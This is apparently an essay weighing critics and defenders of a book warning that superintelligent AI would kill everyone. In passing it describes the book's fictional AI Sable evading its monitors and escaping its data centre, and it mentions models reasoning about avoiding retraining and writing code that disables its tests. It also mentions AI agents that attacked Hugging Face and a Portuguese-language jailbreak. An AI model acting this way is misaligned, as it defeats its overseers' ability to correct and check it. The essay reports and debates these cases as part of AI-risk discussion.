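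The companies also gave up things they wanted. OpenAI paused part of its training and dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. If OpenAI had only wanted to look powerful, it could have issued the warning and released the model anyway.

The Contrarian suspects, more plausibly, that a slowdown might give certain companies extra time to raise their profits before selling shares. An agreement to slow down favors the leading companies, because their rivals have less chance to catch up. The Nation adds that most of what Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed would be voluntary. These are good reasons to examine the companies' proposals closely, but they don't apply to the ban the book proposes, which would stop the leading companies too.

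### Pascal's wager and climate change

Jacob Aron reviewed the book for New Scientist under the headline "No, AI isn't going to kill us all, despite what this new book says". He found the book "extremely readable" but thought it had a "fatally flawed" argument, which he compared to Pascal's wager. He would rather people spent their effort on "problems of science fact" such as climate change.

Blaise Pascal argued in the seventeenth century that you should believe in God even if you think God probably doesn't exist, because belief requires little sacrifice and might bring you infinite happiness. The usual objection is that the same reasoning would support any religion that promised an infinite reward, including religions that contradict each other.

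Yudkowsky and Soares think disaster is close to certain. Aron's comparison would be fair if they thought disaster was very unlikely and asked for a ban anyway because so much was at stake. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, which would make superintelligence a much smaller problem than climate change. A 1 percent chance amounts to 80 million expected deaths. Governments routinely plan for dangers with a 1 percent chance, and this is not usually considered theological.

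Aron's comparison with Pascal works only if the probability of doom is tiny, and to show that he has to refute one of the book's premises. If he did, the objection to Pascal would also apply to AI. At odds of one in a million, someone could reply that AI also has a one-in-a-million chance of saving humanity from a pandemic or an asteroid, and nobody could say which chance was larger.

Bender and Hanna also say in *The AI Con*, in a passage quoted by the magazine Eye, that you would expect people "ostensibly concerned with the future of humanity" to be working as hard as possible for decarbonisation. Yudkowsky and Soares can easily answer this charge of inconsistency, since someone who expects AI to kill everyone within a few decades will naturally work on AI first. Their proposed ban would also reduce demand for new data centres, whose energy use is one of the hype critics' main complaints.

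### Whether doom is a distraction

The best-known statement of the distraction claim is a 2023 editorial in the journal Nature, which urged people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 reply, quotes the editorial's conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". In Prospect's 2026 essay, Jack Stilgoe of University College London warns that people who build regulations around "a future fantasy" give up on governing the technology in front of them.

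Neither version of the objection makes the claim in the book's title less likely to be true. If worrying about superintelligence does distract people from present harms, they have to decide whether the worry is worth the distraction, and that depends on whether the danger is real.

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument as a claim that talk of existential risk has four effects. It brings AI more hype and investment. It lets technology executives dominate the policy debate while they call for self-regulation. Companies can then steer public discussion towards future dangers, and politicians write laws for future systems. According to the argument, if all this happens, nobody deals with the harm AI is doing now.

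Critics of this objection point out that industry executives signed a well-known 2023 statement on the risk of extinction, but so did academics, politicians and people from civil society who had nothing to sell. They add that extra investment could pay for work on present harms as well as future ones.

One of their examples also weakens the hype critics' argument. As Meta's president of global affairs, Nick Clegg said that AI's current problems deserved our full attention and that he was skeptical of futuristic predictions. Meta was building large AI models, so it stood to benefit if people didn't worry about where those models might lead. If a claim is suspect whenever it helps a technology company, then the claim that warnings of doom distract from present harms is suspect too.

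### The experiments on distraction

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June.

The experiment had four groups. One read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to human existence. Another read about immediate harms, a third about AI's benefits, and the control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the groups would differ only in what they read about. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were in the next ten years, and how large their impact would be.

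The frightening headlines slightly raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause an existential disaster, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines had also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen.

| Effect of existential headlines on ratings of immediate harms | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
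|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.18 | not measured | +0.12 |
| Their likelihood (1 to 10) | not measured | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Their impact (1 to 10) | not measured | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only one of the six figures is negative. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments. With that many tests, three or four would look significant at the 5 percent level even if the headlines had no effect, so the researchers adjusted the results for the number of tests. After the adjustment, the fall in perceived impact narrowly missed the 5 percent level, with a p-value of 0.051, and the only result in the table that clearly passed was the rise of 0.18 in the first experiment.

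The fall of 0.42 didn't reappear in the third experiment. The two impact figures average to a fall of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale, so there may be a small effect that the experiments couldn't reliably detect. Half the people in the second experiment were British and everyone in the third was American, which could also explain some of the difference.

Zvi Mowshowitz cites the study in *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*. He thinks people who start to worry about one danger from AI usually worry more about the others. He says Hoes checked the distraction claim and found that it "simply is not true". He adds that she called existential risk "sci-fi doom" when she announced the paper, so she was hardly biased in favour of worrying about it. But Mowshowitz overstates the result. Hoes herself said in a University of Zurich statement that discussion of long-term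 risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

The study also measures something slightly different from what the critics worry about. Reading five headlines is much less exposure than years of news coverage. People can also rate every danger highly in a survey, whereas a parliamentary committee has limited time and must choose which dangers to take up. Stilgoe is concerned about what governments regulate, which a survey of the public can't settle.

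Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) give another reason to doubt that warnings of doom crowd out other issues, since such warnings don't seem to hold people's attention. They found that campaigns about extinction had not produced sustained public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death and have trouble imagining exponential growth. Concern rose when the message was about jobs, relationships or mental health. The issues hype critics raise may therefore draw more attention away from Yudkowsky and Soares's warnings than the reverse.

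### Who takes the blame

The Contrarian makes the complaint about hidden harms more precise by calling superintelligence an "accountability sink", a place where responsibility disappears. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, it says, people talked about a mysterious creature that was more powerful than expected, when they should have asked why OpenAI had built it and switched off its safety lock.

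This is a fair criticism of how some people described the attack. But an AI's makers can still be to blame when it has goals of its own. People who keep tigers are responsible when one gets out, and courts are strict with them because a tiger does what it wants. Yudkowsky and Soares blame the companies for building systems they can't control, which is a harsher charge than careless security.

The Nation also points out that outside investigators revealed many of the year's hacking incidents. One of these investigators was METR, whose staff take the possibility of an AI takeover very seriously, so in this case people who worry about doom helped expose a present harm.

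Congress was considering both distant risks and present harms. The Contrarian credits the latest scare with getting more lawmakers to talk seriously about regulation, including a stalled bipartisan safety bill and new action in states and cities. It also describes a separate bill meant to stop data centres from raising electricity costs. Nobody knows what Congress would have done without the scare.

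### Hype critics and the safety side in 2026

In February 2026 Transformer reported that the left had largely refused to engage with what AI might become. It quoted OpenAI's Joshua Achiam as saying the left had "completely abdicated" its role in discussing humanity's long-range future. By September The Nation, one of America's oldest left-wing magazines, was telling readers to be afraid and calling for aggressive regulation. It also expressed surprise at how many progressive critics had dismissed the hacking reports as marketing.

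Garrison Lovely's book *Obsolete* brings the two sides closer by treating AI as a problem of political economy. According to Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), Lovely argues that "a tiny group of people" with enormous resources is trying to make everyone else obsolete, and that the companies have been open about wanting to replace human labour. Bender considers such ambitions a sales pitch, but Lovely takes them at face value and sees them as a reason to stop the companies.

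He also notes that the alliances have become strange. Elon Musk has sided with a large trade union against the Democrat Nancy Pelosi and the investor Marc Andreessen, and the Trump ally Steve Bannon agrees with Barack Obama's former national security adviser, Susan Rice. The Contrarian reports that Senator Bernie Sanders, whom it calls a newly converted doomer, visited MIRI this year.

Other hype critics haven't changed their position. When someone asked the computer scientist Timnit Gebru to debunk an account of the Hugging Face attack, she replied that she hadn't spent decades on research to explain that the Cookie Monster isn't real. Cory Doctorow, a novelist and technology activist who published *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI* in June, calls catastrophic risk "at best a distraction and at worst a cynical marketing ploy". He thinks a bigger chatbot is no more likely to become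 superintelligent than a horse is to give birth to a locomotive. The horse comparison is an objection to the premise Reachable, while the remark about marketing doesn't dispute any premise.

Yet much of Doctorow's book could appeal to people who fear superintelligence. He defines a reverse centaur as a person who has to serve a machine, such as a warehouse worker whose pace an algorithm sets. He also describes how doctors who routinely relied on AI to read colonoscopies became worse at it themselves. People who have lost a skill can't easily take the work back, and one of his admirers on the safety side has argued that this is how "gradual disempowerment" might begin, the voluntary handover of control to AI that Zvi also expects.

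Some of the book's supporters share the hype critics' worry about who would own the machines. Zvi reports that the physicist Michael Nielsen gave the book five stars but objected mainly that a superintelligence that obeyed its makers would still be extremely destabilizing, and perhaps fatal. Zvi agrees, and says Yudkowsky and Soares seem to regard this as a problem they would love to have. People who distrust the AI companies would find that view hard to accept.

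The two sides could therefore campaign together for outside inspections or limits on new data centres while disagreeing about whether superintelligence is possible. They would still want different laws, because the book's ban would let companies keep running their existing AI systems and so would not help the warehouse worker.

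## Attacks on the authors' record, motives and worldview

In Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, the philosopher Émile Torres accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of hiding what they really want. Torres used to share some views with the people who warn about AI. Torres also accepts most of the book's title claim, agreeing that an uncontrollable superintelligence "would probably annihilate everyone on Earth by default", but thinks nobody is anywhere close to building one.

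Torres disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about what people should do if superintelligence could be made safe. According to Torres, the two men want it as soon as somebody knows how to control it, because they expect it to bring immortality, space colonies and minds copied into computers. The inhabitants of that future would be posthuman, so altered by technology that they no longer belonged to our species. Torres thinks they would replace us, so our species would die out whether or not the machine obeyed its makers.

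### Two meanings of extinction

Torres distinguishes terminal extinction, in which our species dies out, from final extinction, in which it dies out and leaves no posthuman descendants. A virus that killed everybody next year would cause both. If every family chose to become posthuman over several centuries, only terminal extinction would occur. Torres argues that Yudkowsky and Soares count posthumans as part of "humanity", so their warnings of human extinction concern only the final kind.

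The evidence is a set of remarks Yudkowsky made in conversation. He told the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram that he wasn't worried about a better organism replacing him; he was worried that "the organism won't be better". He told Daniel Faggella, who welcomes humanity's replacement, that he would sacrifice all of humanity if that were the only reliable way to get superintelligences that cared about each other and had fun, but added that nobody faces that choice. He has also wondered whether it would be ethical to have ordinary children once people could have enhanced ones.

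Torres is right that Yudkowsky doesn't value our species above every possible successor, and many readers will find that repellent. But the quotations don't show that he wants to get rid of anyone. In one, he sees the case for letting people choose eternal youth without brain upgrades. His remark about clearing "all the humans off the Earth" and leaving it as a park sounds more like moving people than killing them, though Torres reads it more darkly. Torres attributes the same outlook to Soares but quotes nothing comparable from him.

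The claim that our species dies out either way also depends on the premise that people who could control a superintelligence would want posthumans. It would do what they wanted, and they might want cheap energy and better hospitals. In *Move Fast and Kill All Humans*, the novelist Konstantinou worries that alignment will succeed and that powerful AI will then serve a handful of chief executives, investors and military leaders, which could happen even if nobody wanted posthumans.

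### Whether the book conceals its authors' hopes

Torres says the dishonesty starts with the title, which should have specified a superintelligence built in the near future. But the book's introduction limits the claim to a superintelligence built with anything like current techniques and understanding, which leaves room for a safe one later. Torres also quotes the authors as writing that the alignment problem "is possible to solve in principle", so they don't seem to have been hiding their hope of solving it.

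The book is less open about what its authors would like to happen after that. Torres contrasts its statement that "Humanity could still decide not to build it" with a footnote in a 2024 MIRI report, which says that never building smarter-than-human systems "would be tragic" and that MIRI wants people to build them once they know how to do so safely. The two statements are consistent, because someone can oppose building superintelligence now and still want it built later. Still, many readers could finish the book thinking that its authors opposed superintelligence altogether. Konstantinou, who also rejects their transhumanism, thinks they play it down to build a coalition.

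That complaint is fair about emphasis, but "concealment" is too strong, because MIRI published the footnote and Yudkowsky told Sigal Samuel of Vox that he still considers superintelligence desirable in principle. Torres also reports that MIRI doesn't match its employees' retirement contributions, because it doubts they will live to retire. Torres means this as ridicule, but it suggests that the authors believe what they write. The policy also saves MIRI money, however, so it is not clear evidence of their sincerity.

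The omission matters most to people deciding whether to campaign alongside MIRI. Someone who never wants a superintelligence and someone who wants a safe one can support the same treaty today, but they would become opponents if researchers announced they had solved alignment. However, the authors' hopes don't affect whether current techniques would produce a machine that kills everyone.

### TESCREAL

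Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru coined the term TESCREAL for a group of beliefs and movements that they see as one bundle. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, explains the letters roughly as follows:

- Transhumanism: people should use technology to enhance themselves, for example to live indefinitely.
- Extropianism: we should settle space and create or become many kinds of posthuman mind.
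- Singularitarianism: people will create a superhuman intelligence in the medium-term future.
- Cosmism: almost the same as extropianism.
- Rationalism: the community Yudkowsky founded, which tries to help people reason and decide better.
- Effective altruism: the movement that uses evidence and reason to do as much good as possible.
- Longtermism: the effects of our actions on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

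Brennan finds the term useful for showing outsiders what people in Silicon Valley take for granted. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks people will die if AI that could have saved them is delayed. Both assume that human minds aren't unique, that the future will get strange quickly, and that our descendants should spread across the stars. Brennan compares this to the assumptions Republicans and Democrats share, which a medieval peasant would notice.

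Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of these beliefs as though they held them all. Many effective altruists fear AI without being transhumanists. Brennan was writing in Asterisk, a magazine of one of the movements on the list, but Andreessen's case is enough to support the objection. If the same label covers him and Yudkowsky, applying it to someone doesn't show whether they accept the claim in the book's title.

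Brennan also thinks the real disagreement is about facts. Whether people worry more about AI or climate change depends on whether they expect AI to threaten extinction within thirty years. This explains much of the dispute with the hype critics, but less of the dispute with Torres, who shares the authors' fear of an uncontrolled machine but wants a different future from the one they want.

Konstantinou's criticism of the authors' worldview does challenge the claim, part of the premise Unaligned, that almost any goal gives a system reason to seek power. He accuses them of covertly modelling the AI on a rapacious Silicon Valley billionaire, so that a machine with some use for power becomes one that wants all the power it can get. "My desire to cross the street does not compel me to conquer the city," he writes, even if conquest would make crossing slightly easier.

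Konstantinou is right that having a goal isn't enough to make a machine seize power. Suppose you can cross the street safely 99.9 percent of the time, and running the city would raise that to 99.99 percent. For you, the improvement isn't worth a lifetime of fighting for control. A superintelligence might find conquest easy enough to be worthwhile, unless it also wanted things that conquest would spoil. So the authors also need to show that seizing power would be easy and that the machine would care about little else.

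### Torres's case for a permanent ban

Torres engages most directly with the argument on whether alignment is possible. The authors think it is, at least in principle, but Torres sees no reason to believe them. Torres quotes the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who points out that a superintelligence would keep learning and rewriting its own code. Yampolskiy compares guaranteeing that every new version will be as safe as the last to building a perpetual motion machine.

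If one of the authors' harshest critics is right, any superintelligence would eventually kill everyone, whatever methods its makers used and however long they waited. His claim is stronger than the one in the book's title. It also implies a stricter policy, because lifting a ban once researchers knew enough would still lead to disaster.

The comparison with perpetual motion is weaker than it seems, because physicists rule out such machines by the conservation of energy, and nobody has established a similar law about safety. If each rewrite carries a 0.1 percent chance of a fatal mistake, the chance of avoiding one through a thousand rewrites is 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 37 percent, and it keeps falling towards zero with further rewrites. But if each version could make the next rewrite half as risky as the one before, the total risk would never exceed 0.2 percent.

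Yampolskiy's argument therefore works only if the risk doesn't shrink fast enough. A machine that cared about people would have a reason to reduce the risk, because it would want its successors to care about them too. Nobody knows how to build such a machine, or whether it could check a mind cleverer than itself. Torres may turn out to be right, but although alignment looks very hard, which is a reason to doubt it can be done, that doesn't prove it impossible.

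A permanent ban would also be harder to enforce. Torres condemns the authors for accepting military action that might start a nuclear war, but Brennan can't see how anybody would enforce Torres's own moratorium without threatening force. Konstantinou adds that the human brain runs on about 20 watts, so a dangerous AI might someday fit in a small data centre that inspectors would struggle to find. A permanent ban would have to deal with such data centres, while a thirty-year ban might expire before they become possible.

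Brennan responds by criticizing the worldview of Torres, who has called for people to slow or completely halt technological innovation. Brennan points out that only about half of children lived to fifteen through most of history, compared with 96 percent today. That is a good reason to reject a halt to all innovation, but not a halt to superintelligence alone, which would still let a country keep its vaccines.

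### The predictions that failed

Yudkowsky has been predicting the arrival of world-changing technology since he was a teenager, and several of the dates he gave have passed. Garfinkel (2022) collected some of the worst examples in *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates*.

The criticism of Yudkowsky's record that reviewers repeat most often concerns nanotechnology, which would build things atom by atom. Torres and Shariatmadari both write that he expected it to destroy humanity by 2010. The date comes from an essay he finished in 1999, when he was about twenty, which Garfinkel quotes at length. In it, Yudkowsky guesses that nanotechnology will arrive "no later than 2010". He then says that somebody would almost certainly misuse it, and hopes that superintelligence will arrive first. Torres and Shariatmadari treat his date for the technology's arrival as a date for human extinction.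 His guess was still wrong, because the nanotechnology had not arrived by 2010.

In 1999, Yudkowsky also expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015 and self-improving AI in 2020. He quotes these predictions in an imaginary dialogue in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), attributing them to "a certain teenaged futurist".

Torres also says that in 1996 Yudkowsky predicted that the singularity, the moment when computers become more intelligent than humanity, would come in 2021, and that he soon changed the date to 2025. A later version of his essay, *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5* (Yudkowsky, 2001), contains the reasoning behind the first date. Yudkowsky starts from the premise that computing speeds double every two years. Once AIs as fast as people do the research, the first doubling takes two years, the next one year, and the next six months. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ +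 … adds up to four years, at which point the speed becomes infinite in theory.

In a passage that the blogger Papworth reproduced, Yudkowsky compares the growth of computing speed with the processing power of a brain and concludes that "the numbers match in: 2021". If that means computers match the brain in 2021, the series ends in 2025, which may be why Torres gives two dates, neither of which proved correct.

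In 2001 Yudkowsky expected his institute, now MIRI, to build an AI that would surpass people "sometime between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010". He called this only a guess and said it depended heavily on funding. The institute was also developing a programming language called Flare. According to its documentation, Flare would solve problems that no other language realistically could.

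A forecast from 2008 matters more to the book. In a debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky pictured "a brain in a box in a basement", an AI that a few programmers would write using little computing power and that would then rewrite itself. He thought it at least plausible that economic output would grow by twenty orders of magnitude in little more than a week. Hanson put more weight on computing power and data. The basement scenario now looks unlikely because the companies leading the field spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres and equipment, though Garfinkel doesn't count the forecast as settled.

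The story of Sable still depends on a sudden jump in ability, although its AI has far more chips than a box in a basement would. The authors have moved towards Hanson in assuming that dangerous AI needs many chips. Their ban works only if that is true, because inspectors couldn't find a box in a basement.

### How much a missed date should count

Garfinkel thinks Yudkowsky has a mixed record at best and tends to state dramatic views too confidently, so people shouldn't defer to him more than to any other smart person who has thought about AI for years. But Garfinkel thinks misaligned AI deserves extremely serious attention. He also says he chose his examples because they were bad, and that a full survey would surely look better.

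That choice makes a large difference. Suppose a reader thinks Yudkowsky is equally likely to be a reliable forecaster, whose near-certain claims are right 95 percent of the time, or an overconfident one, whose near-certain claims are right only half the time. The reader should then give one of his near-certain claims about a 72 percent chance of being true. Suppose also that the reliable forecaster misses 20 percent of dated forecasts, which are harder, and the overconfident one misses 60 percent. If Yudkowsky made three dated forecasts and missed all three, the reader's estimate should fall to about 52 percent. If somebody picked the three misses from twenty forecasts, it should fall only to about 70 percent, because even a reliable forecaster would probably miss at least three of twenty.

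This calculation applies only to readers who are taking Yudkowsky's word for it. It also treats all his claims alike, although most of the failed forecasts were about when a technology would arrive, and the title claim has no date. Someone can be repeatedly wrong about when a technology will arrive and still be right about its effects.

The nanotechnology forecast is closer to the title claim than the others because part of it was also conditional. He predicted that if people built the technology, somebody would almost certainly misuse it. Nobody tested that part, so it doesn't count as a failure, but it shows that at twenty he was already close to certain about what an untested technology would do. His record is therefore a good reason to discount the phrase "vanishingly unlikely", and an even better one to discount the 99.5 percent chance he gave Kevin Roose, which also depends on timing.

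Other people's dates have been no better. *How We're Predicting AI* covers 95 predictions of when AI would arrive, some from as early as the 1950s, using a database that researchers at Yudkowsky's institute assembled. It reports that experts' dates were indistinguishable from those of non-experts, and from past predictions that had already failed. Missing a date is therefore weak evidence that Yudkowsky is worse than his colleagues, though it is a good reason not to put much trust in anyone's date.

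Yudkowsky (2016) wrote in a comment on the economics site Econlib that he didn't know what year AGI would arrive and that "nobody else has good knowledge either". Yet he later told young listeners of Lex Fridman's podcast not to expect a long life. That is still a forecast about timing, but it is much harder to prove wrong than a specific year.

Shariatmadari responds to the authors' record by arguing that a serial doom-monger can still be right. He quotes the book's list of dangers that people played down, from leaded petrol to Chornobyl, as a counterweight to the failed prophecies. He also warns readers about their own motivated reasoning, since few people want to believe that everyone they know will die. His reply is a good reason to read the argument, but not to accept it.

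### Earlier apocalypses

In a 2026 Palladium essay, Ben Landau-Taylor argues that past predictions of doom follow a pattern. Scholars describe something that could destroy civilization if it went far enough, and their argument is often sound. Then they or their popularizers leap to the claim that it will happen soon. The public waits twenty or thirty years and loses interest, usually without anyone having refuted the original argument. The more careful writers avoid definite predictions, so they never have to admit a mistake. Landau-Taylor notes that Yudkowsky now makes a point of not giving dates.

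This is a better objection to the urgency of the ban than to the claim in the book's title. Landau-Taylor grants that the failure of popular forecasts may have little bearing on the more rigorous case for doom.

His examples also failed in different ways. Between the world wars, British politicians expected bombers to wipe out civilization. London, Dresden and Tokyo did burn, but the Second World War killed about 7 percent of Europe's population, roughly the same share as the Thirty Years' War. The politicians were right about the bombing but overestimated its effects. Someone who expects a rogue AI to kill millions but not everyone is similarly distinguishing between a disaster and the end of humanity.

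In the 1970s, many people feared that industrial pollution would make the world uninhabitable. Landau-Taylor credits industry with solving the problem, but he also says that most wealthy countries made the new filters and treatment plants compulsory. Nobody knows how bad the pollution would have become if governments had ignored it, so this case can't count as a false alarm. Paul Ehrlich's prediction of mass starvation in the 1970s is a better example of one. Yudkowsky and Soares would presumably welcome a ban that made their own warning seem as dated as the fear of acid rain.

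### Reviews of a subculture

Some reviewers were more interested in the people around Yudkowsky than in his argument. Watkins calls him "not a serious person" and the rationalists "an often racist cult". He thinks the book is really about Yudkowsky's fear of death, and cites his grief for his brother Yehuda, who died in 2004 aged nineteen. That may explain why Yudkowsky cares so much, but hating death could give him a motive to notice a real danger as well as to imagine one. Watkins himself says he can't tell whether AI will kill us all. He also writes that Yudkowsky thinks AI can never be aligned, which contradicts the sentence Torres quotes from the authors.

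Karpf, who also complained about the book's definition of intelligence, jokes that rationalism is to Silicon Valley as Scientology is to Hollywood. He says it isn't exactly a cult, "but it's not not a cult". He imagines that even if Yudkowsky had become a science fiction writer, he would have started a cult of his own, as L. Ron Hubbard did.

The joke suggests caution about counting the experts who agree with Yudkowsky, though it doesn't make the title claim less likely. If a hundred people fear AI because they read the same essays, their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached the conclusion separately. Some of the alarm inside the AI industry did come through Yudkowsky. Konstantinou reports that Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, first took superintelligence seriously after hearing him give a talk. Yudkowsky also introduced Legg and his co-founder Demis Hassabis to Peter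 Thiel, who invested $2.25 million in the company.

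## Which critics safety researchers answered, and how well

Safety researchers wrote few detailed answers to the reviews with the largest audiences. Their longest replies were mostly to people who already worried about AI but thought the book's case was weak or its authors were overconfident.

### Who received a reply

Max Harms answered Clara Collier's Asterisk review at length in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025) and wrote a reply of similar length to Bentham's Bulldog. Zvi collected the first responses in *Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Anyone Dies* the week the book came out, then answered several critics himself in a second roundup.

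| Critic | Position | Reply from the safety side |
|---|---|---|
| Collier | Worries about superintelligence | Full post by Harms, section of Zvi's second roundup |
| Will MacAskill | Worries about superintelligence | Section of the same roundup |
| Bentham's Bulldog | Puts the risk of AI catastrophe at 2.6 percent | Full post by Harms |
| Barnett and colleagues | Expect very capable AI, oppose a pause | Point-by-point reply by S.K. |
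| Marcus | Thinks little of current models, wants governments to worry more | Section of the same roundup |
| Becker | Hype critic | None apparent |
| Chilson, Karpf, Torres | Doubt that superintelligence is near, or reject the authors' outlook | Unclear |

No safety researcher seems to have answered Becker directly, though David Stephen did in Irish Tech News. It is harder to tell whether any answered Chilson, Karpf or Torres, because people in this field often argue on podcasts and social media. Karpf calls his running commentaries on such books "hate-read" threads, which may discourage patient replies.

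Zvi explained why some critics got no reply, writing that the worst reviews were easy to dismiss because they came from sources that are "reliably terrible" on such subjects. He also declined to name the people who say a superintelligence would freely choose to love humans, and told readers not to be distracted by "noise".

That is a sensible use of limited time, but it left readers of The Atlantic or The New York Times with few replies to weigh against the reviews. The book's online supplement answers many standard objections, but readers have to work out which page applies to which review. The lack of a reply is poor evidence that an objection was weak. For example, Becker's point that mental abilities may develop separately is better than Marcus's point about malice, but only Marcus got a careful answer.

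Critics who shared the book's concern didn't always get patient replies either. Zack Robinson, who runs the Centre for Effective Altruism and sits on the trust that helps oversee Anthropic, wrote on Twitter that the evidence for imminent existential risk was "far from airtight" and that the book treated doom as a foregone conclusion. Zvi fairly replied that a conditional prediction isn't a foregone conclusion. But he also questioned whether Robinson had read the book, complained that the thread read like "corporate speak", and said he now expected worse conduct from Anthropic. These last objections are about framing, and the book's defenders dislike that kind of objection when reviewers make it.

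Some of the book's supporters thought allies shouldn't argue with it at all. Zvi quotes a joke by the writer Aella in which a man warns the public about an asteroid while his fellow scientists complain that he never addressed their objection that it is 20 percent slower. But an asteroid's speed determines how long people have to prepare for it, and Collier's main complaint is about speed.

### Collier's objection

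Collier says the book depends on "fast takeoff", in which AI jumps quickly from below human level to above it on most or all intellectual tasks. Yudkowsky and Soares give the idea two sentences in their introduction and never defend it. She thinks they need it to support their claim that humanity gets only one shot at aligning a superintelligence. Gradual progress would let people find and fix problems in systems nearly as capable as the dangerous ones.

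She points out that progress so far has followed fairly predictable scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the computing power and data that go into it. AI has already spent years between the intelligence of a village idiot and that of Einstein, a range Yudkowsky once predicted it would cross in almost no time.

Collier also says that Yudkowsky has drawn the same conclusion from two different technologies. In 2006 he assumed that programmers would write an AI by hand, and he expected it to end up with alien values. Now he expects alien values because companies grow AIs rather than write them by hand. She argues that if the danger comes from superintelligence itself, it shouldn't matter how companies build today's chatbots. If today's chatbots are evidence, the book should also mention what companies have fixed. The book describes Sydney, the Microsoft chatbot persona that raged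 after failing to break up Kevin Roose's marriage, but such hostility is now extremely rare, even though hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT every week.

Harms remembers the old argument differently. As he recalls, it held that nobody knew how to write down the right values or a procedure for finding them, and that this was a problem before any AI began to improve itself. He thinks the book discusses chatbots because readers know them and they show what tools engineers have. His reply answers the charge of inconsistency fairly well, since two technologies can share a flaw.

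Harms does less well on Sydney. Collier had said that current techniques do "a reasonably good job" of preventing overt hostility. Harms offered to bet that alignment researchers wouldn't say they had solved alignment for present models, but that would be a much stronger claim than Collier's. His better reply, in the same post, was that overt hostility is only one sign of trouble, and that models also write code that quietly disables the tests meant to check it.

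In the comments under his post, Collier said that companies had fixed some of these failures and could probably fix most of the others with a little work. She attributed some of the rest to incentives, since flattery keeps users engaged. She wrote that, if past failures are a guide, people have less to fear from the technical problem than from their own laziness and pursuit of power.

### Whether the argument needs an intelligence explosion

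Harms tested Collier's claim against an eight-point summary of the book by Peter Wildeford, a forecaster who works on AI policy. The first four points are that superintelligence is possible, that AI minds are alien and opaque, that training can't simply make them nice, and that nearly any AI will want power. None of these depends on how fast AI improves. Harms also says that Yudkowsky and Soares made Sable unable to improve itself much until people had lost control, to show that their argument didn't need an intelligence explosion.

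The book also doesn't require a single dominant AI. Harms quotes a passage in which Yudkowsky and Soares say they could have told a story about thousands of superhuman machines waiting for the right day to act. Zvi, who compares reading Collier's review to "arguing with a phantom", adds that several equally powerful AIs would make things worse, because their makers would be racing each other and would have less to spend on safety.

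Steady progress doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion either. *AI 2027*, a scenario by a group of forecasters, starts from current trends, and its AIs become good enough at research to speed up their own development. Collier had cited the same scenario because its AIs grow more capable over years, which gives people chances to catch them. Both descriptions are accurate, but in the scenario's worse ending people don't act on the warnings they get.

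Collier conceded the point about the explosion, saying that she had chosen the most extreme wording from several drafts and that it was inaccurate. But she still thinks the story needs "a pretty radical discontinuity" between the first human-level AI and earlier systems. After reading an earlier version of the review, Yudkowsky had told her that his arguments didn't depend on fast takeoff, and she disagreed with him too.

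Her evidence is the night Sable's makers leave it thinking for sixteen hours. By morning it has a plan to get around its training and out of its data centre. One commenter objected that several details of her summary were wrong. The book says Sable's thoughts weren't unprecedented, because models had been caught thinking about how to avoid retraining as early as 2024. Sable's new strength comes from three technical advances, which the commenter compared to those separating GPT-4 from GPT-5. Sable also didn't invent its private way of reasoning, since its engineers had already let it think in long lists of numbers instead of English.

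Another commenter accepted these corrections but thought Collier's argument still held. On page 123, Sable's thinking changes so much that its monitoring tools stop working, and the same change makes it more capable. In a more gradual story, those tools might have begun to fail while Sable was still too weak to escape.

Collier then asked why, if Sable is just a stronger version of existing models, lessons from those models wouldn't help contain it. The book's best answer is an example showing that safeguards can fail in a situation that looks only slightly different to the people who designed them. Companies trained chatbots in English to refuse requests for methamphetamine recipes, but in 2024 users could still get around the training by asking in Portuguese.

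But once a company learns about the Portuguese trick, it can train the model in Portuguese too. The example shows that safeguards often have gaps, and that people can find and close them when the first failure isn't fatal. Collier says the book goes further and claims that "deep" capabilities will eventually defeat any "shallow" trick. She calls this a decision about adjectives, because nobody has explained how to tell a deep safeguard from a shallow one. None of the commenters offered a way to distinguish them.

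### One attempt, with practice

Harms's best point is about what it means to have one shot. If an asteroid were on course for Earth, people might have only one chance to deflect it, but their existing spacecraft would still be useful. Likewise, he says, research on current models is relevant to superintelligence but insufficient.

A medical example shows how both ideas can be true. Surgeons learned a great deal from practising heart transplants on dogs for years, but not enough to save the first patient to receive another person's heart, whom Christiaan Barnard operated on in 1967. The new heart worked, but the patient died of pneumonia after 18 days because the drugs that stopped his body from rejecting the heart had also weakened his defences.

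Whether practice is enough is a matter of degree. If research on weaker systems raises the chance of aligning the first deadly one from 2 percent to 20 percent, the chance of disaster is still 80 percent. If it raises the chance of alignment to 70 percent, the chance of disaster is 30 percent. People get only one attempt in either case, so knowing this doesn't help anyone judge which figure is closer to the truth.

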